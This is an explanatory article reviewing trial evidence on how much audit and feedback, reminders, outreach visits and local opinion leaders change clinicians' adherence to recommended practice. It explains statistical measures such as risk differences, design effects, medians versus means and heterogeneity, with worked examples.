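# How much audit and feedback, reminders, outreach visits and opinion leaders change professional practice

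## The four strategies and how their effects are measured

Audit and feedback, reminders, outreach visits and local opinion leaders are four common ways of getting health professionals to follow recommended practice. Health services need them because clinicians often know of a guideline but don't follow it. Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Local opinion leaders*, cite estimates from around 2000 that 30% to 40% of patients do not get the care that research supports, and that 20% get treatments known to be harmful. Care was no better in more recent trials. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, found that 39.4% of patients in the typical control group received the care in question, though researchers tend to pick problems where care falls short.

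Much of the evidence on the four strategies comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research. A systematic review gathers all trials on a question that meet criteria set in advance and summarises their results. Cochrane's Effective Practice and Organisation of Care (EPOC) group covers research on how to change what professionals and health services do.

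### What the clinician sees or hears

**Audit and feedback** means measuring a professional's or team's performance over a period and giving them the result. Health services also call it a dashboard, a report card, benchmarking or a practice profile. The data may come from patients' charts, electronic records, surveys or administrative files, and the result may be given on paper, on screen or in conversation. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes a trial in West Yorkshire, England, in which general practices received a report every quarter. The report showed how the practice ranked against others on measures such as high-risk prescribing and whether its figures had improved. It also suggested changes and included a template for an action plan.

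A **reminder** is a prompt to take a recommended action, usually at the moment of decision. Cochrane's *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health* (2009) gives the example of a doctor who is ordering antibiotics for a child with an ear infection and sees a pop-up with the evidence on the best dose and duration. Reminders can also be slips of paper in a chart. On-screen reminders built into the record system clinicians already use are called clinical decision support. Reminders differ from audit and feedback mainly in timing. A pop-up appears while the clinician is with the patient it concerns, whereas a quarterly report shows a pattern across many patients and is read when the clinician isn't seeing them.

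In an **outreach visit**, a trained person visits professionals at their workplace to change a specific practice. A pharmacist might spend 15 minutes with a family doctor, reviewing the evidence on a drug that the practice overuses and asking what makes the overuse hard to stop. The visitor may bring figures on the doctor's own prescribing. Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (2007) lists "academic detailing" as another name for the strategy. "Detailing" is the drug industry's word for a sales representative's call.

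A **local opinion leader** is a colleague whom peers regard as credible and trustworthy, and whom the organisers enlist to promote a practice. The EPOC (2015) taxonomy defines the strategy circularly, as the use of "identifiable local opinion leaders to promote good clinical practice". Flodgren and colleagues attribute the leaders' influence to colleagues' respect for their competence and accessibility rather than to rank, and so distinguish them from "champions", whom management appoints. In 14 of the 24 trials they reviewed, researchers identified the leaders by asking professionals in a questionnaire which colleagues they learned from. Recipients may then get anything from an informal chat to a lecture. In three of the trials, a patient's doctor received a one-way fax that summarised the evidence about the patient's condition and was endorsed by opinion leaders.

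These strategies are rarely used alone. An outreach visitor may deliver feedback, and an opinion leader may make outreach visits. In Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), 56% of the groups in the trials also received education and 15% received reminders. Such additions are called co-interventions. If one group gets feedback plus a workshop and the other gets nothing, the difference between them is the combined effect of the feedback and the workshop. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers must give both groups the workshop.

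### Adherence

Most of these trials measure adherence, the share of occasions on which clinicians carry out the recommended practice. If 100 patients should have a statin and 52 get a prescription, adherence is 52%. Some programmes aim to make a practice less common, and reviewers reverse the figure for these so that higher is always better. For a trial that aimed to reduce episiotomies (surgical cuts during childbirth), Flodgren and colleagues counted the women who did not have one. Reviewers also require data on what clinicians did with real patients, so they exclude trials that measured only knowledge or performance in a test.

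Adherence is a better test of behaviour change than patient outcomes are, even though patients care about their health rather than adherence. According to Kwan and colleagues, the immediate goal of decision support is to change what the clinician does, and how far patients then benefit depends on how strongly the practice is tied to their health. A pop-up that doubled the use of a weakly effective drug, for example, would change practice but do little for patients. Noah Ivers, who led the latest Cochrane review of audit and feedback, dropped patient outcomes altogether in the protocol, *Update of a Cochrane Systematic Review*, because practice outcomes are more directly attributable to the intervention and vary less in kind. A trial also needs far more patients to detect a change in heart attacks or deaths than a change in prescribing, because heart attacks and deaths are rare and have many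 causes.

The measure depends on the records, which is a weakness. Ivers and Foy point out that routine data make measurement fast and cheap but often lack the detail to judge whether a treatment suited a particular patient. A clinic can also raise its score by recording more of what it already did.

### Risk differences and percentage points

The basic measure of effect is the risk difference: adherence in the intervention group minus adherence in the control group, in percentage points. ("Risk" is simply the epidemiologist's word for a proportion.) Two groups seldom start level, so many reviewers also subtract the gap that existed before the intervention. That gives the adjusted risk difference:

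adjusted risk difference = (intervention − control, after) − (intervention − control, before)

Take an invented trial.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention group | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Control group | 44% | 49% | +5 points |
| Gap | −4 points | +3 points | **+7 points** |

The intervention group started 4 points behind the control group and finished 3 points ahead, so the adjusted difference is 3 − (−4) = 7 points. Subtracting the control group's gain of 5 points from the intervention group's gain of 12 gives the same answer. Anyone who looked at the intervention group alone would have credited the programme with all 12 points, when 5 of them probably came from whatever was improving care everywhere.

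Subtracting the starting gap between groups can overcorrect, because part of that gap is often chance and would have shrunk anyway. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 25 hospitals in two Chinese provinces to cut antibiotic prescribing for children with upper respiratory infections. Prescribing fell from 82% to 40% in the intervention group and from 75% to 70% in the control group. Subtraction gives an effect of 37 percentage points, but the trial's own estimate, statistically adjusted for the starting rates and other differences, was 29. Flodgren and colleagues subtract the starting gap wherever a trial reports one, while the 2026 audit and feedback review defines the risk difference as the plain gap between the groups. Over many randomised trials the starting gaps should roughly cancel out, so the choice matters much more for one trial than for a pooled figure.

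A bigger source of confusion is the difference between percentage points and relative change. In the West Yorkshire trial, high-risk prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2% of patients, a drop of 2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 27.7%. If the same result is measured as adherence, meaning the share of patients who were not prescribed something risky, it rises from 92.8% to 94.8%. That is still a change of 2 points, but a relative improvement of only about 2%, because the relative change is calculated from a much higher starting figure.

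Cochrane's reviewers add to the confusion by writing percentage points as "%". In the outreach review, the median improvement of 5.6% is in percentage points, while the median of 21%, for outcomes on a continuous scale, is a relative improvement. The two figures therefore don't show that visits work four times better on continuous outcomes.

Some reviewers also give an odds ratio, which is the odds of the recommended practice in one group divided by the odds in the other. An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a rise in adherence from 50% to 60%, or from 10% to about 14%. Kwan and colleagues analysed their data using both odds ratios and risk differences, which are measured in percentage points, because pooled risk differences can be less stable when trials start from very different levels of adherence. Percentage points are easier to use, though, because a difference of 7 points means that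 7 more patients in every 100 receive the recommended practice.

### Why trials randomise whole practices

Researchers testing these strategies generally randomise whole practices, hospitals or teams, a design known as a cluster trial. Randomising individual patients usually fails because a doctor who has had an outreach visit about antibiotics cannot forget it when treating a patient in the control group, and colleagues will hear about it too. Of the 129 trials in the review by Kwan and colleagues, 113 were cluster trials.

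The price is statistical. Patients of the same practice tend to get similar care, so the hundredth patient from one practice adds much less information than a patient from a new one. The intracluster correlation coefficient, or ICC, measures this similarity. It is the share of all the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters: 0 means that patients of one practice are no more alike than strangers, and 1 means that they are all treated identically. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, give values below 0.05 as typical. That sounds negligible, but it is not, because the size of the cluster multiplies it:

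design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the average number of patients per cluster. Dividing the actual sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independently randomised patients that would provide the same information.

A trial with many patients can still have a small effective sample if they come from few practices. Suppose a trial has 20 practices with 200 patients each, 4,000 in all, and an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the effective sample is about 365. Doubling the patients in each practice would raise it only to about 382, while doubling the number of practices would raise it to about 730.

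A common mistake, called the unit-of-analysis error, is to randomise practices but analyse patients as if they had been randomised individually. Suppose the two groups in the trial above ended 7 percentage points apart, with adherence near 50%. An analysis that ignored the clusters would give a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of about 4 to 10 points, which would look like clear evidence that the programme worked. The correct interval is about −3 to 17 points, so the programme may have had no effect. As Higgins and colleagues warn, the error produces false positives and gives the faulty trial too much weight when reviewers combine it with others.

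Kwan and colleagues found this unit-of-analysis error in 18 of their 113 cluster trials. They corrected for it by multiplying each trial's margin of error by the square root of the design effect. When a trial did not report its ICC, they used a typical value from a published database. Flodgren and colleagues found the error in 5 of 24 trials, which were the only 5 that tested opinion leaders without any co-intervention. The error makes an estimate look more certain than it is, without changing the estimate itself, so the trials that best isolate the effect of opinion leaders have the least reliable statistics.

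Trials that randomise few clusters can also end up with groups that differ at the start. The hospital trials in that review randomised between 6 and 37 hospitals, with a median of 17. With so few hospitals, chance can easily put more of the better ones in one group, which is a large part of the reason for adjusting for baseline differences.

### Two ways to summarise many trials

The older Cochrane reviews in this field mostly use a "median of medians", a method that Jeremy Grimshaw and colleagues developed for a 2004 review of guideline programmes. It works as follows:

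1. For each trial, the reviewers calculate the adjusted risk difference for the main outcome. If the trial has several main outcomes, or names none, they calculate one for each outcome and take the median.
2. They line up these single figures, one per trial, and take the median of the line.
3. They report it with the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the results.

An interquartile range of 3 to 9 points thus means that a quarter of the trials found effects below 3 points and a quarter found effects above 9. In *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014) justify the method on the grounds that unit-of-analysis errors are frequent and the trials cover very different clinical problems. Medians suit such trials because they use only each trial's estimate and not its margin of error, which unit-of-analysis errors distort. However, an unweighted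 median counts a trial in 6 hospitals as much as a trial in 250 practices, so Ivers and colleagues weighted their median by the number of professionals.

The alternative is a meta-analysis, which produces a weighted mean and a confidence interval. Trials with more information get more weight. Reviewers in this field usually use a random-effects meta-analysis, in which they assume that true effects differ from place to place and estimate their average.

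Readers often confuse the interquartile range with the confidence interval, which looks similar on the page. The interquartile range describes how widely the trials' results are spread, while the confidence interval describes how precisely the average is known. Adding a thousand trials would make the confidence interval much narrower but leave the interquartile range about as wide as before. The spread is more relevant to a health service that wants to know what its own programme might achieve. To show it, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues recommend a prediction interval in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*. This is a range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie.

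The two summaries can also give different values for the typical effect, because a few trials with very large effects raise a mean but barely change a median. If five trials find effects of 1, 2, 4, 9 and 30 points, the median is 4 and the unweighted mean is 9.2. A similar pattern probably explains much of why the 2026 audit and feedback review has a median of 2.7 points and a weighted mean of 6.2 from the same 177 trials. Both figures are valid, but anyone who compares a median from one review with a mean from another may see differences between strategies that do not exist.

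### Heterogeneity and certainty

Trial results would scatter even if every programme had the same true effect, because samples differ by luck. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond that. The usual measure is I², from *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* (2003):

I² = 100% × (*Q* − *df*) / *Q*

*Q* is the sum of the squared distances between each trial's result and the pooled result, weighted by the trial's precision, and *df* is the number of trials minus one. If the trials differed only by chance, *Q* would be close to *df* and I² close to zero. With 41 trials and a *Q* of 160, I² is (160 − 40) / 160, or 75%, which means that three quarters of the variation is beyond what chance would explain. Because I² is a proportion, it does not show how many points apart the trials are. Very large trials can have a high I² even when their results differ too little for a clinician to notice.

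Kwan and colleagues pooled their trials despite an I² of 76%, although they acknowledged that pooling is generally inadvisable at that level. They did so partly to show how little we can learn from such a large literature about when decision support is worth having. Flodgren and colleagues judged their trials too different to pool and reported medians instead.

Reviewers finally rate how far to trust a result, using a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024, *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*). Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Reviewers mark it down for bias in the trials, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs that unfavourable trials went unpublished, or indirectness, meaning that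 the trials' question differed somewhat from the review's.

Most of the main findings on these strategies are rated "moderate certainty". Under the current definition, in Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), this means the true effect is likely to be close to the estimate but may be substantially different. Flodgren and colleagues still used the older definition, which says that more trials would probably affect confidence in the estimate and might change it. Under either definition, the rating applies to the pooled estimate, not to the effect one hospital would get by copying the strategy. Flodgren and colleagues lowered the rating of their main result one level for bias but did not lower it for inconsistency, although effects in the middle half of their trials ranged from 3.5 to 14.6 points.

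## Pooled trials of audit and feedback

Audit and feedback is one of the most studied ways of improving care. Cochrane's current review covers 292 randomised trials with 678 arms (the groups that a trial compares). On average, feedback raised adherence by a few percentage points, but about a quarter of the results showed no gain.

### What the trials tested

Physicians received the feedback in 237 of the trials (81%). The most common targets were prescribing, in 138 trials (47%), and test ordering, in 103 (35%). Only 26 trials took place in low- or middle-income countries. Crawshaw, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying behaviour change techniques in 287 randomized controlled trials*, examined nearly all the same trials and found that 56% took place in primary care and 40% in the United States. The pooled estimates therefore come mostly from doctors in rich countries, many of them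 family doctors, and are a weaker guide to how nurses, or hospitals in poorer countries, would respond.

Many programmes contained much more than a report. Crawshaw and colleagues broke each one into "behaviour change techniques", the smallest components that might change what someone does, such as setting a goal or naming a credible source. The median programme used five techniques, and one used 29. Of the arms they classed as treatment, 71% included instruction on how to carry out the practice, such as a guideline, and 52% included comparison with peers.

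Crawshaw and colleagues found that 45% of control groups also received at least one behaviour change technique, and the most common techniques were the same as in the treatment groups. Part of the overlap comes from trials that compared two kinds of feedback, where Crawshaw and colleagues counted the less intensive kind as the control. In other trials, both groups got a guideline or a lecture and only one also got feedback. Feedback may have less effect when added to a guideline than on its own.

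Cochrane's reviewers judged 133 trials to be at low risk of bias, 113 at high risk and 41 unclear, which adds up to five fewer than the total. The high-risk share, about two in five, is large and would matter most if weak trials exaggerated the effect. Ivers and colleagues tested for this in 2014 using a smaller set of 98 comparisons. After adjustment for other differences, high-risk trials had effects 6 to 7 points larger than low-risk trials. Only 15 of the comparisons were high-risk, and chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.375), though some exaggeration remains possible.

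### Why the median is 2.7 points and the mean 6.2

Cochrane's main results come from 177 trials that compared groups with and without feedback and reported 558 outcomes for whether clinicians carried out the recommended practice. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points (interquartile range 0.0 to 8.6). In a meta-analysis of the same trials, the mean improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The reviewers rate the certainty of the mean as moderate.

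The mean is more than twice the median, mainly, it seems, because a few very large gains raise the mean. The best quarter of results starts 5.9 points above the median, while the worst quarter starts only 2.7 points below it. The extremes were even more lopsided in Cochrane's 2006 edition, where the median was 5 points and results ranged from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 70.

Weighting may also explain some of the gap. The meta-analysis gives more weight to trials with larger effective sample sizes, which could raise or lower the mean depending on whether those trials found larger effects.

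The median and the mean are useful for different decisions. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), another chapter of Cochrane's handbook, explains that a median with its interquartile range describes the "range and distribution of observed effects", whereas a meta-analysis estimates the average effect. A hospital planning a single programme should look first at the median and interquartile range. Half of the results were below 2.7 points, so a manager who promises the board 6 points is promising more than most programmes delivered. A ministry that pays for 100 programmes of similar size should look at the mean, because its total gain is the number of programmes times the average gain, and a few big successes make up for many failures. This assumes that the ministry's programmes resemble those in the trials.

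The interquartile range also makes programmes look somewhat more variable than they are, because part of the spread in the observed results is luck.

Neither figure separates the effect of feedback from that of the interventions delivered with it. The 2026 review found larger effects in programmes with more co-interventions, so a feedback report alone probably achieves less than the pooled figures suggest. However, Cochrane's 2012 edition found feedback alone about as effective as feedback with other components. Adding components doesn't guarantee success. Cochrane's *Multifaceted interventions that include audit and feedback versus no intervention*, a table of individual trials from an earlier edition, includes a 1998 trial on the care of high blood pressure and depression. Feedback plus outreach visits changed adherence by −0.6 points after adjustment for baseline, and the same combination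 with a quality improvement team changed it by +0.85 points.

### What an odds ratio of 1.47 means in points

The review also gives a pooled odds ratio of 1.47, with a confidence interval of 1.31 to 1.64. An odds ratio is a relative measure, so the gain in points depends on the baseline. If *p* is adherence without feedback, then

adherence with feedback = (1.47 × *p*) / (1 − *p* + 1.47 × *p*)

At a baseline of 50%, for example, this is 0.735 / 1.235, or 59.5%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for both ends of the confidence interval.

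| Adherence without feedback | Adherence with feedback | Gain in points | Gain at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.0% | +4.0 | +2.7 to +5.4 |
| 30% | 38.7% | +8.7 | +6.0 to +11.3 |
| 50% | 59.5% | +9.5 | +6.7 to +12.1 |
| 70% | 77.4% | +7.4 | +5.3 to +9.3 |
| 90% | 93.0% | +3.0 | +2.2 to +3.7 |

A programme that adds 3 points to a baseline of 90% has the same relative effect as one that adds 9.5 points to a baseline of 50%. The gain is smaller at 90% partly because a practice that already treats 90 patients in 100 correctly can improve by 10 points at most. The table also helps explain how an odds ratio of 1.47 is compatible with a mean gain of 6.2 points. The trials started from many different baselines, and some had little room for improvement.

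The conversion is least reliable at low baselines because it assumes the same odds ratio at every baseline, whereas Cochrane found larger effects where baseline performance was lower. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?* (Foy, Eccles and colleagues, 2005) reports the results of the 2003 edition as a relative risk of non-adherence, with a median of 0.85, meaning that feedback typically prevented 15% of lapses. That would be a gain of 1.5 points at a baseline of 90% and 7.5 points at 50%, both within about 2 points of the table. At a baseline of 10%, though, lapses would fall from 90% to 76.5%, a gain of 13.5 points instead of 4. The two measures come from different sets of trials, and a service that starts near the bottom cannot predict its gain from either one; it needs results from trials with similarly low baselines.

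### The estimate from 2003 to 2026

The median effect reported in Cochrane's review of audit and feedback has fallen with each main edition since 2003. The table's figures for the first two editions come partly from Ivers and colleagues, who compared the successive reviews.

| Edition | Search ended | Trials included | Trials behind the median | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
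| 2003 | January 2001 | 85 | 47 | 7 (2 to 11) |
| 2006 | January 2004 | 118 | 49 | 5 (3 to 11) |
| 2012 | December 2010 | 140 | 49 | 4.3 (0.5 to 16.0) |
| 2025 and 2026 | June 2020 | 292 | 177 | 2.7 (0.0 to 8.6) |

The last row covers two versions of Cochrane's current edition, one published in March 2025 and the other in 2026. The trials, results and conclusions are the same in both abstracts, so the 2026 version adds no new evidence. Cochrane does not state on its summary page what changed. The reviewers searched again in February 2022 but only listed the eligible trials they found as awaiting classification, so the newest trials in the estimate are more than six years old.

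Much of the decline in the table is more likely due to changes in method than to feedback becoming less effective. The reviewers changed which trials they counted, which outcomes they used and how they combined them.

The 2003 and 2006 editions pooled trials of any programme that included feedback. For 2012, the reviewers kept only trials in which feedback was the core of the programme. They dropped a trial if someone would plausibly have run the other components without feedback. The current edition again includes any trial with feedback in at least one arm.

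The choice of outcomes probably matters more. In 2012 the reviewers used each trial's primary outcome, or the median if there were several. For the current edition they extracted every practice each trial targeted, about three per trial. Researchers tend to choose the practice they most expect to change as the primary outcome, so adding the others is likely to lower the median. The older method could also hide much of what a trial found. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback versus no intervention*, another table of individual trials, reduces a 2003 trial with 21 outcomes on asthma and angina care to a single figure of −0.8 points. Still, McKenzie and Brennan advise that each trial should contribute only one outcome to a summary of this kind. If each of the 558 outcomes counted once in the current median, a trial with 21 outcomes would have as much weight as 21 trials with one outcome each.

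Weighting can change a median drastically. In the 2012 edition of the Cochrane review, the reviewers weighted trials by the number of professionals, and the effect is clearest for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as the number of tests ordered. The median relative improvement for these outcomes was 16% in the 2006 edition and 1.3% in the 2012 edition. The 2012 interquartile range was 1.3% to 28.9%, so the median equalled the lower quartile. This happens when at least a quarter of the total weight falls on one value, which here probably came from one very large trial. The drop from 16% to 1.3% may therefore have little to do with how well feedback worked.

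For adherence, weighting made much less difference to the median. When Ivers and colleagues reanalysed the 2012 data without weights and with the high-risk trials restored, the median rose from 4.3 to 4.4 points, but the upper quartile fell from 16.0 to 10.9. Much of the apparent drop in the upper quartile between 2012 and the current edition, from 16.0 to 8.6, could therefore also come from the weights.

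There is some evidence that feedback has become more effective. Ivers and Foy write that, according to the analyses in the 2025 edition, effects have "slightly increased over the past decade", perhaps because designs have improved. They don't give the size of the increase. The difference between the 2012 median of 4.3 points and the 2025 mean of 6.2, both cited in the same passage, doesn't measure it because, as explained above, the mean is higher than the median even within the same trials. An analysis that applies one method to trials of every year is a much better guide to the trend than a comparison of editions.

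### A stable estimate and a charge of stagnation

Ivers and colleagues published an earlier analysis of this kind in 2014. They arranged 98 comparisons of feedback with usual care, from 62 trials, in order of publication and recalculated the median after adding each trial, as if someone had kept the review up to date for 25 years.

The median gain was 5.7 points by 2002, after 51 comparisons. It was 3.5 by 2006, after 86 comparisons, and 4.4 with all 98. Ivers and colleagues concluded that the estimate had been stable since 2003, when only 30 trials had been published. They judged this by eye, because the analysis had no confidence intervals. The fall from 5.7 to 3.5 is not trivial, but it is small compared with the spread of the results, which hardly changed. The interquartile range was about 2 to 11 points in 2002 and 1 to 11 at the end, so after more than 30 further trials a health service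 was about as unsure as before of what its own programme would achieve.

The average effect had stayed stable, but Ivers and colleagues argued that the later trials had not shown how to do feedback well. They wrote that the field habitually tried to "re-invent the wheel". In 47% of the 62 trials, clinicians received feedback only once, and in 61% the feedback came without an explicit goal or an action plan. Earlier trials had suggested that feedback works better from a supervisor or respected colleague, yet only 6 of the 32 trials after 2002 used one. None of the 32 combined explicit goals with an action plan.

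Foy and colleagues had made the same complaint in 2005, after trying to use the 2003 edition to plan feedback on diabetes care for British general practices. They wanted to know whether to show doctors how they compared with others, how often to send reports, whether to post them or send someone in person, and what to do about the worst performers. Only four of the 85 trials in the review concerned diabetes. The review contained five direct comparisons of different ways of giving feedback, and only one found a difference. Foy and colleagues concluded that feedback would remain "an unreliable approach to quality improvement" until researchers learned how and when it works best.

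Ivers and colleagues concluded that feedback clearly worked on average, so it might no longer be ethical to spend money and clinicians' time testing it against usual care, at least for common conditions in common settings. They argued that researchers should instead compare different kinds of feedback. They made an exception for professions and behaviours that few trials had covered, where a small number of new trials could check whether the usual effect holds.

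Ivers and colleagues' criticism is fair about the waste but somewhat too confident about what the earlier trials had established. They criticised researchers for giving feedback only once when the evidence favoured repeating it. In the current Cochrane review, however, repeated feedback is associated with smaller effects, the opposite of what the reviewers expected. Both findings come from comparisons across trials that differ in many other ways, so neither is firm. Researchers who ignored the advice in 2010 may not have made their feedback much less effective.

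Of the 287 trials that Crawshaw and colleagues examined, 127 appeared between 2011 and 2020. In *Reinvigorating stagnant science*, Grimshaw, Ivers and colleagues proposed "implementation laboratories", in which researchers work with a health service that already sends out feedback and test different versions on its clinicians. Such a trial costs less because the data and reports already exist, and the service can adopt the better version at once.

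### Antibiotic prescribing as a test within one behaviour

The evidence from Cochrane's current edition is mostly against the common explanation that effects vary widely because feedback suits some tasks better than others. The trials cover tasks as different as prescribing aspirin after a heart attack and ordering fewer X-rays, but in analyses planned in advance, the effects for prescribing and for test ordering were similar to those overall. However, prescribing is a broad category, and trials about a single class of drugs would allow a stricter test.

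*Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) pooled 56 trials from a search that ran to May 2024, four years later than Cochrane's search. Feedback reduced prescribing on all four of the paper's measures.

| Outcome | Trials | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume of antibiotics prescribed | 21 | 11% (5% to 16%) | 97% |
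| Starting an antibiotic unnecessarily | 16 | 23% (13% to 32%) | 72% |
| Excessively long courses | 4 | 13% (6% to 19%) | 86% |
| Choosing a broad-spectrum antibiotic | 17 | 17% (7% to 25%) | 96% |

These are relative reductions, not percentage points. If doctors start an unnecessary antibiotic for 40 patients in 100, a 23% reduction brings that down to about 31, a drop of 9 percentage points. If they do so for 10 in 100, the drop is about 2 points. The smaller effect on total volume makes sense because total volume includes prescriptions that patients needed.

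Xu and colleagues found 23% fewer unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions on average with feedback. Each unnecessary prescription is a lapse, so this result can be compared with the 2003 edition of the Cochrane review, which found a median of 15% fewer lapses for feedback in general. Because one figure is a mean and the other a median, the difference is weak evidence that feedback works especially well on antibiotic prescribing.

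The results for total volume varied a great deal between trials, even though all the trials concerned one class of drugs in one setting. The confidence interval is a better guide to the size of these differences than the I² of 97%, because I² can be high even when very large trials barely differ. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.03 on the logarithmic scale that reviewers use for ratios. When I² is this high, a random-effects analysis weights the trials almost equally, so the standard deviation between trials is roughly the standard error times the square root of the number of trials (21), or 0.14. This gives a rough 95% prediction interval for the rate ratio of about 0.66 to 1.2. After the next programme of this kind, antibiotic volume could plausibly fall by a third, stay the same or rise by a fifth.

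Differences between clinical tasks therefore can't be the main reason the effects of feedback vary so much. Xu and colleagues point out that the trials defined their outcomes differently, which would make results vary even if doctors had responded identically. They also note that researchers did not consistently check whether clinicians received the feedback as planned, so some weak results may come from reports that few doctors opened.

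## Pooled trials of reminders

Reminders raise adherence by about as much as audit and feedback do, typically by a few percentage points and by much more in a minority of trials. The effects are similar even though a reminder appears while the clinician is deciding what to do, whereas few doctors open a feedback report.

### Paper and on-screen reminders

Cochrane has three reviews of reminders, divided by how much of the work a computer does. *The effect of manually-generated reminders delivered to providers on paper* (2019) covers reminders that staff prepare by hand, such as a note on the front of a patient's chart. *Computer-generated reminders delivered on paper to healthcare professionals* (Arditi, Rège-Walther and colleagues, 2017) pools trials in which a computer identified patients who were due for care, such as a mammogram, and the doctor received a printed prompt. Cochrane's 2009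 review covers on-screen reminders.

| Type of reminder | How researchers tested it | Comparisons | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, on paper (57 trials) | Alone, against usual care | 39 | 8.45 (2.54 to 20.58) |
| | Added to another strategy | 12 | 4.24 (−1.09 to 5.50) |
| Computer-generated, on paper (34 trials) | Alone, against usual care | 27 | 11.0 (5.4 to 20.0) |
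| | Added to another strategy | 13 | 4.0 (3.0 to 6.0) |
| | Either | 40 | 6.8 (3.8 to 17.5) |
| On-screen (28 trials) | Either | 32 | 4.2 (0.8 to 18.8) |

Paper reminders seem to work better than on-screen ones, but the difference probably has more to do with the trials than with the format. About 70% of the trials that Arditi and colleagues reviewed appeared between 1980 and 2000. Trials published up to 1990 had a median gain of 12.4 points and later ones about 6, although chance could explain that gap (p = 0.28). The reviewers suspect that poor methods inflated the early results. Trials with few patients also had larger gains than trials with many (11.8 points against 4.9), a pattern that can arise when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished.

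Baseline differences may matter too. Only 14 of the 40 comparisons reported adherence before the reminders started. In these, the median gain after subtracting the initial difference between groups was 3.9 points, almost the same as for on-screen reminders. But half of the 14 came from trials among disadvantaged patients, where reminders generally achieved less.

Reminders raised adherence by a median of 4.2 percentage points in trials with disadvantaged patients and 10.3 points in the others, even though adherence among the disadvantaged patients started at about 20% rather than 36% and so had more room to rise. Arditi and colleagues suggest that cost and access to care may have been stronger barriers than anything the doctor did. Reminding a doctor to order a mammogram doesn't help a patient who can't pay for one. Reminders also don't seem to teach doctors to remember, since two trials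 alternated periods with and without them and neither found that the effect carried over.

Manual reminders also did worse than other strategies, such as reminders sent to patients. Across 14 direct comparisons, adherence was a median of 7.9 percentage points lower with manual reminders. Cochrane rates this evidence as low certainty, but advises services to prefer computerised or patient reminders where they have them.

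### Why a reminder adds less to an existing programme

In both reviews of paper reminders, the gain was much smaller when clinicians already had another strategy in place. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the other strategy left less room for improvement. Median adherence was 27.4% in control groups that received another strategy and 21.8% in those with usual care.

Nearly three quarters of patients in the first set of control groups still weren't getting the recommended care, so the ceiling can't be a lack of room for improvement. More plausibly, the strategies correct the same lapses. Letters to patients were one of the most common co-interventions. If a letter has already prompted a patient to ask for a mammogram, the paper reminder in the chart has one less omission to correct, and the remaining patients are those whom neither is likely to help.

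Arditi and colleagues also report an alternative explanation from the 2009 review, that researchers may combine strategies when the behaviour is hard to change. In that case the smaller gain would come from the difficulty of the task, not from overlap between strategies. Trials with four groups (reminder, other strategy, both and neither) would be the fairest test, because the task is the same in every group. Six of the trials had this design, but the pooled medians mix them with trials that made only one of the two comparisons, so the medians can't distinguish between the two explanations.

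A large trial in Catalonia tested the effect of adding reminders to feedback. The region's main primary care provider had sent clinicians monthly feedback since 2006, with a list of patients whose care fell short. In *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback to improve adherence*, Coma, Medina and colleagues (2019) randomised 269 health centres to continue with feedback alone or to add pop-ups for ten recommendations, which appeared when a doctor or nurse opened a listed patient's record. After six months, clinicians had corrected 27.5% of the lapses in the centres with pop-ups and 22.8% in the others, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 10 points, which they considered clinically relevant.

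Coma and colleagues report a 20.6% improvement and call it higher than most earlier results, including the Cochrane median of 4.2%. But 20.6% is a relative change (27.5 divided by 22.8), while the Cochrane median is in percentage points. The Catalan result is 4.7 percentage points, close to the Cochrane median. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* (2025), a later review, repeats the 20.6% figure without explaining this. Even 4.7 points overstates the effect on overall adherence, because the trial counted only patients whose care already fell short.

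The same clinicians improved by 7.5 points when pop-ups reminded them to screen diabetic patients for eye damage, but by only 1.2 when pop-ups reminded them to encourage smokers to quit. Referring a patient for screening takes a moment, whereas a conversation about smoking takes time and may not work. Gains in the middle half of the on-screen trials varied more widely, from 0.8 to 18.8 points, so the task probably explains only part of the variation.

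### A meta-analysis of 122 trials

The largest analysis of on-screen reminders is the 2020 meta-analysis of clinical decision support by Kwan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2009 review. They pooled 122 trials with 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support raised adherence by a mean of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), which would take typical adherence from about 39% to about 45%.

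The 5.8 points is a mean, so it is better compared with the mean of 6.2 for audit and feedback than with the 2009 median of 4.2. The two means are almost the same, as are the pooled odds ratios, 1.43 for decision support and 1.47 for feedback.

Prescribing improved least, by 4.4 points, and documentation most, by 7.1. Kwan and colleagues also ran a "best case" analysis that used only the largest improvement in each trial. This raised the mean to 8.5 points, which is best read as an upper limit because choosing the largest result afterwards favours improvements that are partly due to chance. Even with that improvement, more than half of the patients in a typical programme would not get the recommended care.

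Some programmes did far better, with gains of 10 to 62 points in the top quarter of trials.

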